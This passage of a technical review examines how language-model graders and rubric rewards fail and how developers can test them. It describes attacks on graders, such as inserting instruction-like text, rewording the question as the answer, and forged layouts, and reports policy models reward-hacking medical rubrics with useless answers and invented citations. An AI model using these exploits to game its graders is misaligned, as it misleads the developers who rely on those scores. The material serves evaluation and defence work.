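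Published attacks on graders of medical answers are hard to find apart from this one. The earlier experiment on 300 clinical questions, in which naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward, is close to an attack, but it mainly exploited how the score adds up. The empty replies, persuasive sentences and selected covering reports in earlier sections all come from other fields, and nobody seems to have tried them on a medical grader.

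Testing a medical chatbot is different from testing a grader. MedSafetyBench, for example, measures whether medical models comply with harmful requests. A chatbot that refuses every such request could still be a poor grader, and a good grader could reduce the damage from one that complies by blocking its answer.

### Exploits against generated medical rubrics

Dai and colleagues attacked medical rubrics on a much larger scale, as part of a method for training models without human data. A model writes a clinical task and a rubric based on medical references. As in *Rubric Armor*, an adversary then writes a useless answer that meets as many criteria as possible. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and a grader scores both. If the honest answer does not beat the useless one by at least 20 points out of 100, the model revises the task and the rubric, up to twice.

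By this test, nearly 99% of the generated tasks were exploitable. This figure overstates the problem, because a task counts as exploitable even if the honest answer wins by 19 points, and an answer written with the rubric in view has an advantage over one written without it. The size of the gap is more informative. In the runs with a 9-billion-parameter model, the useless answer scored an average of 43 points higher than the honest one before the repairs and 1 point higher after the repairs that the team kept, so even the repaired rubrics scored the two about equally on average. When the adversary attacked again after a first repair during training, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

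One example resembles the paracetamol case. The question was how to weigh stroke prevention against the risk of bleeding for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who has had several falls. The exploiting answer gave the patient one point for age on a standard stroke-risk scale instead of two, and recommended a reduced dose of the blood thinner apixaban. Patients normally need to meet two of three conditions, involving age, weight and kidney function, to get the reduced dose, and only this patient's age was known. The original rubric penalised neither error. After the team added criteria for both, the average reward for the policy model's answers to this question fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

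The team also collected 12,147 cases from training in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring answer when a model compared the two without the rubric. The medical runs supplied 7,032 of these, and the rest came from finance, law, science and consulting. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted them by cause:

- In about a third of all cases, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised.
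- Loosely worded criteria caused 29% of all cases and 35% of the medical ones. A criterion that asks whether the answer "mentions" something can be met by a passing remark.
- In 14% of all cases, the rubric itself was wrong, out of date, or insisted on one of several defensible conventions.
- Invented citations accounted for 10% of the medical cases, but for 2% or none in the other fields.
- A missing requirement for useful content caused no more than 1% of cases in any field.

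Invented citations are a particular danger in medicine because good medical answers are expected to cite evidence. Suppose a criterion gives points for naming a supporting study and its number of patients. A grader given only the answer can't distinguish a real trial of 4,812 patients from an invented one. The policy model therefore earns the same reward for either, and inventing a trial is easier than recalling a real one. Dai and colleagues recommend that medical graders use retrieval to look up cited studies.

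These results weaken the argument that medicine is special because its faults are omissions. Graders may be poor at noticing missing content, but the generated rubrics already had plenty of criteria for content and failed mostly because they did not penalise falsehoods. About four-fifths of the criteria added by the repairs rewarded good content instead of penalising errors, which complicates this conclusion. But the repairs addressed the adversary's useless answers, while the sorted cases came from the policy model's own answers, and the two may have had different faults.

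No clinician confirmed which answer in each pair was better or why, so the percentages depend on language models' judgments of medical answers, and the reliability of those judgments is itself in doubt.

The benefit of repairing the rubrics is easier to check, because HealthBench Professional uses physicians' rubrics that were not used in training. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 42.4 after training on unrepaired rubrics and 53.3 with the full method. It scored 50.6 when training improved the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics but used no adversary, so the attacks account for only 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained. The ranking and margins held when GPT-5.4, the benchmark's official grader, regraded the answers.

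### Reusable medical criteria

Writing a rubric for every case is expensive even when a model drafts it. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) replaced case-specific criteria with 29 general principles. They grouped HealthBench criteria with similar meanings, had experts correct the groups, and wrote one principle for each group, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. For each question, a model selects the principles that apply, and a grader scores the response against them to produce the training reward. Models trained this way were competitive with those trained on physicians' case-specific criteria.

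A general criterion against unsupported claims could catch an overdose that nobody foresaw. But the grader has to find the false claim on its own, so this criterion depends more on careful reading than one that specifies the right dose does. The reward also gives a dangerous error no extra weight. Each good feature counts as +1 and each error as −1, and the reward is the average over the selected criteria. If an answer meets seven positive criteria and the eighth is an error to avoid, making that error lowers the reward from 0.875 to 0.75.

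### Whether medical results carry over

Mathematics and code are better than medicine for measuring how often a grader fails. Accepting a lone colon as the answer to a mathematics problem is always an error, so no expert has to confirm it. A program can run code to test whether it works. In medicine, several doctors usually have to judge each answer, and they may disagree.

Medical results may not even carry over from one country to another. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted rubrics with plain translations of the originals. In a Brazilian case about acute chest pain, the translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number, and none of 54 responses earned them. When the criterion named the Japanese number, 48 did. Across all conversations that were identical in both versions, the grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Yet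 the ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same, so a developer looking only at the ranking would not have noticed the problem.

Some of the findings also appear to apply outside medicine. Dai and colleagues found the same broad kinds of exploit in every field they tested, although the proportions differed. Unpenalised falsehoods were the most common kind in finance and law, at 39%, while faulty rubrics were the most common in the tests on science and consulting, at 32%. A larger model they trained only on generated medical tasks also improved by 6.6 points on a finance and law benchmark and by 8 points on one covering science, finance and consulting. These fields, like medicine, lack an answer key. A developer working in law could reasonably expect the same kinds of fault, but would have to measure how often they occur.

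Researchers can also get firm ground truth in medicine by planting the error themselves. If they take an answer that doctors have approved and move the decimal point in the dose, they know the new answer is wrong.

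## How to check that a grader has read the answer

A developer in any field can plant an error in a good answer and see whether the grader's verdict changes. The developer should first check that the answer reached the grader, because the result means little if it didn't.

### Did the answer reach the grader?

When a grader assesses an AI agent, a program called a renderer usually converts the stored record of the agent's actions into text for the grader to read. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a renderer that left out what the grader was supposed to assess.

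The graders had to say whether a step by an agent was a mistake. Agents often act without writing a message, by filling in a structured field that names a tool and its inputs. The renderer copied the messages and ignored that field, so 53 of the 60 steps were blank when the graders saw them.

The files still matched their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. A hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was written, so a file that was wrong from the start still passes the check. Adding a second checking program may not help either. Two such programs, written separately from the same plan, both accepted a test case in which a tool's result didn't match any tool call.

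The verdicts did not reveal the omission. The graders could answer yes, no or "cannot decide", and each judged every step twice. The table covers only the cases where the text ended at the step being judged, and it counts the blank steps that a grader called a mistake both times.

| Grader | Blank steps that were mistakes (26) | Blank steps that were correct (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
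| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |

Luna could not see the steps it was grading, yet it marked 20 of the 26 mistaken steps as wrong, and it marked correct steps as wrong slightly more often. A developer who looked only at the mistaken steps would have credited it with catching 20 errors. Opus 5 abstained at least once on every blank step, which was the sensible response, but the analysis counted an abstention as finding no error.

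That choice helped produce a false result. The team wanted to know whether a grader is more likely to call a step a mistake when it can read what happened afterwards. With the tool calls missing, Opus 5 flagged 15 more mistaken steps and 2 more correct ones when it could read the later text, a difference of 13. After the team restored the calls, the difference fell to 2.

Xia and colleagues propose four tests, none of which needs a live grader:

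- Put an action only in a structured field, and look for it in the finished text.
- Break each requirement on purpose, and see whether its checker objects.
- Make a check fail, and confirm that nothing from the failed run reaches the grader.
- Change a file after its last check, and confirm that the pipeline refuses it.

Controls like these stopped 18 of 19 constructed faults, and the remaining one, a leftover script, never ran. The team knew the code when they wrote the faults, and they studied only one pipeline, which they chose because they already knew about the omission. The frequency of such omissions is therefore unknown, but looking for one takes little effort. A developer can start by reading a few grader inputs exactly as the program sends them.

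### Does the grader have what it needs?

A grader may receive the whole answer and still lack the material to judge it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not allow an estimate. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same grader also had the passages, it found a price range in one of them.

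The team then varied only the material given to the graders. On one collection of factual claims, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three graders scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet the worst grader with the source scored well above the best one without it.

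Giving the grader more material did not always help. On news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary to the source removed 82% of the precision gained from the source. A reference did help on questions with a single answer, as it had in Lin's experiment with Taiwanese examinations. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the grader still found 98% of the errors it had found with the whole source.

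The authors work for a company. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, and most of the quantitative predictions they derived from a theory of regulation failed. But they directly measured the gain from showing the source, so that result doesn't depend on the theory.

### Changing one part of the input

If the right text reaches the grader, the developer can change one part of it at a time. Substituting a good answer to a different question tests whether the grader connects the answer with the question. Shuffling the answer's words destroys its meaning, so a grader that still accepts it is probably matching words. Detecting a planted error, such as 62 km/h in the train answer, requires the closest reading because the topic, style and nearly all the words stay the same.

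*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) reports several of these tests, run on graders in a public competition. Each grader read a text, a question and an answer, and scored the answer from 0 to 100. The organisers then corrupted one part of this input. The paper's body text and table captions differ on which test produced which scores, and the table below follows the captions.

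| Grader | Original items | Answer to another question | Question replaced or shuffled | Answer shuffled, or source text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 67.4 | 59.4 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 49.4 | 26.4 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.4 |

Nearly all the corrupted items deserved a score close to zero. Mistral's average barely moved in any test, so its scores on the original items are also weak evidence of how good those answers were. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano did react to the corruption, but they still gave answers to another question at least three-quarters of the original average score.

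Some of the remaining points may be fair. The swapped answer usually came from a question about the same section of text, so it could occasionally be relevant. When a question did not fit the text, some of the systems writing the answers correctly replied that the text did not cover it, which deserves a high score. The organisers doubt that this explains why the scores dropped so little. All three graders are small or cheap models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably do better on such crude changes.

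A harder test is to plant an error in the answer and see whether the verdict changes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on scientific claims, about two in three relevant edits left the verdict unchanged. The developer also has to run the grader on the original answer, because a grader that rejects both versions has not noticed the error. The useful figure is the share of pairs in which the grader accepts the original and rejects the altered version.

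A developer can also keep the answer fixed and change something that should not affect the grade. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues held 1,520 responses constant and found that the grader's verdicts shifted when they told it what those verdicts would mean for the future of the model it was grading.

### Grading twice, once against a false reference

One check is to replace the true reference answer with an absurd one. If the grader accepts the same answer against both references, it can't have compared the answer with the reference. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a defence.

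They assume an attacker who knows the question but not the answer. The attacker's strategy φ converts a question *q* into a candidate answer *â* = φ(*q*). It is a blind attack if, for every question, the verdict is independent of the true answer *a* once the question and the candidate are fixed:

EvalLLM(*q*, *â*, *a*) ⊥ *a* | *q*, *â*

In other words, replacing the reference does not change the probability of either verdict. Testing this fully would require grading many times against many references, so the team has the grader mark each answer only twice, first against the true reference and then against an unrelated false one, and combines the two verdicts with a fixed rule. In the train example, the false reference could be "penguin".

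| Candidate answer | Against "72 km/h" | Against "penguin" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The train averages 72 km/h." | Accept | Reject | Correct |
| "62 km/h" | Reject | Either | Wrong |
| "How fast, on average, is a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours?" | Accept | Accept | Attack |

The last candidate only rewords the question. The team used this attack in the experiment because their early trials suggested that modern models mostly resist plain commands. For each of 600 questions from six datasets, they had GPT-4o write a right answer, a plausible wrong answer and a reworded question. The table shows how many of the 600 each grader accepted.

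| Grader | Reworded questions, one grading | Reworded questions, both gradings | Right answers, one grading | Right answers, both gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

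With one grading, GPT-4o accepted 95.8% of the reworded questions and o1 accepted 99.8%. With both gradings, each model's F1 score for detecting attacks happened to equal its acceptance rate with one. GPT-4o lost only 19 of 587 right answers, and o1 lost none.

Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 52.4%. It let few reworded questions through, but it also labelled 375 of the 600 right answers as attacks. In the single grading, it had accepted 502 of the 600 wrong answers, so it was hardly comparing answers with the reference. A second grading by the same model could not fix that.

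The instructions probably explain much of the very high acceptance rates. Under the standard prompt, the grader was to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question", and 0 if it stated an answer different from the reference. A reworded question aligns with the question and states no answer, so a grader that followed these instructions literally would output 1. This would also explain why o1 accepted nearly every reworded question while the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 62%. The authors attribute GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower rate to its limited grasp of language. They did not try a prompt that required the answer to match the reference.

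The second prompt has a related problem, because it describes the attack it is meant to expose. It instructs the grader to output 1 for input that aligns with the question "even if rephrased or paraphrased". The high F1 scores show that a capable grader can recognise a reworded question when told to look for one. The prompt would not help a grader spot other blind attacks, such as the forged layout that won AlpacaEval 2.0, and the experiment did not include them. A cleaner test would use prompts that differ only in the reference.

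### What the second grading misses

The decision rule works best against attacks that succeed almost every time. Suppose an attack gets a "yes" with probability *p* whatever the reference, and the gradings are independent. The attack passes if the grader accepts it the first time and rejects it the second, so its chance of passing is *p*(1 − *p*). That is under 5% when *p* = 0.95, but 25% when *p* = 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest using several false references. If the grader had to reject an answer against three of them, no attack of this kind could pass more than about 11% of the time, though an honest answer would also have more chances to be wrongly flagged.

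A partly wrong answer passes easily. A reply that gives 72 km/h but falsely adds that no train can exceed 100 km/h matches the true reference and not "penguin", so it counts as correct under the rule. The two verdicts show that the reference influenced the grader, but not that the grader read the rest of the answer.

Even an empty answer could pass, depending on why the grader accepts it. A grader that compares the reference with its own solution will accept a lone colon against the true reference and reject it against "penguin", just as it would a correct answer. If the grader fills in missing content from whatever reference it has, it will accept the colon both times and the test will catch it. Liu and colleagues did not test empty replies, so a developer who uses the second grading should still submit some separately.

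The method also needs a reference answer, which is usually unavailable for safety verdicts, paper reviews and long medical answers. A developer could instead reverse a criterion in the rubric and check whether the verdict reverses, but this experiment provides no evidence on how well that would work.

### What defences cost in ordinary accuracy

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used *RobustJudge*, a test suite that compares many attacks and defences under the same conditions, to apply 15 attacks to deliberately poor answers. Eight made a fixed change, such as inserting text made to look like an instruction or finished reasoning, and the other seven searched for a version of the answer that would score well. The most successful attack combined fixed insertions. On machine translation, it succeeded in 94.6% of attempts with absolute scoring and 51.1% with pairwise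 comparison, averaged over four graders.

The first of those figures can include attacks that didn't raise the answer's score. With absolute scoring, the study takes the change in the score, subtracts any change in an automatic measure of the answer's quality, and counts anything above zero as a success. An attack can therefore succeed if the inserted text lowers the quality measure and the grader doesn't deduct for it. By this count, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. But the average adjusted gain with GPT-5 was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of those successes were probably small.

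The team tested eight defences on translation. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. The third column shows the share of clean answers that the three filters let through. For the other defences, it shows how well clean answers kept their scores.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary performance kept | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% | Almost none |
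| Perplexity filter on short windows of text | 21.7% | 40.0% | One measurement per window, plus one |
| Language model that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% | One model call |
| Perplexity filter on the whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two measurements |
| Structured separation of instructions and answer | 59.8% | 84.1% | Almost none |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% | Almost none |
| Warning about attacks | 61.8% | 93.0% | Almost none |
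| Repeating the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% | Almost none |

The defences that have little effect on honest grading also do little to stop attacks. Structured separation worked slightly better than it appears to from its row in the table, because the attack success rate without a defence was about 66% in its own comparison.

Li and colleagues recommend the language-model filter as the best compromise, based on a measure that weights successful attacks and lost ordinary performance equally. The filter scores 30.3, where lower is better, but using no defence would score about 29.9, better than all eight defences. The right weights depend on how common attacks are. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contained an attack, the filter would block about 330 of the 990 honest ones. That could be acceptable in a competition where a person reviews the blocked entries, but not in a service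 that has to answer everyone.

None of the attacks adapted to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the filters than these figures suggest.

The wording of the grading prompt mattered about as much as any defence, but not in a consistent direction. The next table shows how often the grader failed to prefer the good reference translation under one attack, which inserts text to make the grading task look already complete. The last column gives results for a prompt that the team assembled by testing components one at a time.

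| Grader | Plain prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

The Arena-Hard prompt was the best of the four for Llama and the worst for Mistral. The paper claims that its optimised prompt consistently beats the existing ones, and it did much better than most of them for three of these graders. But it did worst on OpenChat, the model on which the team had tuned it against this same attack. They tuned it only on Chinese-to-English translation, while these figures also cover other language pairs. A developer should therefore repeat the tests after changing the model or the prompt.

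### Using dissent as a warning

Disagreements between graders can show which items need a closer look. In the ELOQUENT tests, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano placed 82% of ordinary answers in the same third of the scale, but only 65% of answers taken from another question. But agreement was 85% when the organisers shuffled the words of the question, so agreement does not show that an item is sound.

A majority vote loses some of this information, because graders that lean towards acceptance can outvote the few that notice a fault. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. A majority vote reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an item whenever at least 4 of the 14 models objected reduced it to 2.8%.

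A lower threshold for rejecting an item can catch many more bad items while rejecting few good ones. If each of 14 independent graders catches a bad item 25% of the time, at least eight will object to it about 1% of the time, and at least four will object 48% of the time. If each wrongly objects to 4% of good items, four or more will object to about 0.2% of them. Real graders share errors, so a developer would have to set the threshold using labelled examples, and 14 calls per item is a lot for routine grading.

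### Which check fits which failure

The table lists the main failures with a way to test for each and the repair that has the best evidence.

| Failure | Test | Repair and evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer never reaches the grader | Compare the final input with the source record | Checks that block faulty input stopped 18 of 19 constructed faults (Xia and colleagues) | One pipeline |
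| The grader lacks the source | Grade known errors with and without it | Supplying the source raised balanced accuracy from about 0.57 to 0.78 (Kumar and colleagues) | An added reference can undo the gain |
| The grader accepts empty answers | Submit several kinds on every type of question | Training on truncated answers cut acceptance from 1.1% to 0.1% (Zhao and colleagues) | Tested only on similar replies |
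| The verdict ignores the reference | Grade again against a false reference | With GPT-4o, accepted attacks fell from 575 to 2 of 600 (Liu and colleagues) | Fails with weak graders |
| The grader obeys text in the answer | Insert a command into a bad answer | A language-model filter cut attack success from about 60% to 27% (Li and colleagues) | Blocks a third of honest answers |
| A searched phrase inflates the score | Grade with and without the phrase | Pairwise comparison removed most of the effect (Raina and colleagues) | Little help against persuasion |
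| One call covers too many criteria | Regrade in smaller groups | Sharding raised kappa from 0.60 to 0.79 on 116 criteria (Akinwande and colleagues) | No clear gain on short rubrics |
| A covering memo argues for acceptance | Grade with and without the memo | Sharding with an opposing advocate cut false acceptance from 50.5% to 16.3% (Akinwande and colleagues) | Rejects a quarter of good work |
| The rubric omits something important | Compare answers without the rubric | Repair against a deliberately bad answer raised correct choices from 70.1% to 77.1% (*Rubric Armor*) | Only indirect evidence on training |
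| Polished wording raises the score | Grade several faithful rewrites | None shown to work | A stricter prompt lowered all ratings |

### Spending a small budget of human review

Experts who have time to read 200 answers could spend the first 30 readings on complete cases, each with the exact input, the verdict and the grader's explanation. Thirty readings have a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 10% of cases, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects 1%. *not all judges are equal the letter vs the spirit*, a LessWrong post, describes a fault found by reading thirty cases. The grader had noted that a response discussed the wrong subject but still passed it, because its guidelines covered only false claims about the right subject. No agreement statistic would have explained why the response passed.

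The experts could use another 60 readings to build a test set with planted errors. They approve 60 good answers, then change one important detail in a copy of each, such as a dose, a date or a "not". If the grader accepts all the originals and rejects all the altered copies, its false acceptance rate for errors of that kind is probably below 5%. The set can be reused to test another model or prompt without more expert time.

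The remaining 110 should go to answers the grader accepted, because rejected answers can't contain a false acceptance. About 80 could be a random sample and 30 could be answers that a second grader objected to. The random sample is necessary because graders often make the same mistakes, and a second grader won't object to a mistake it shares. If the experts find nothing wrong in the 80, probably no more than about 4% of accepted answers are bad.

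That last result is valid only until the model changes. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that systems drift towards whatever the grader recognises, so comparing the grader with a fixed set of human labels stops being meaningful and each evaluation cycle needs new human judgments. The experts should therefore draw a fresh sample of accepted answers after a round of training. They can reuse the planted errors if nobody has used them in training.
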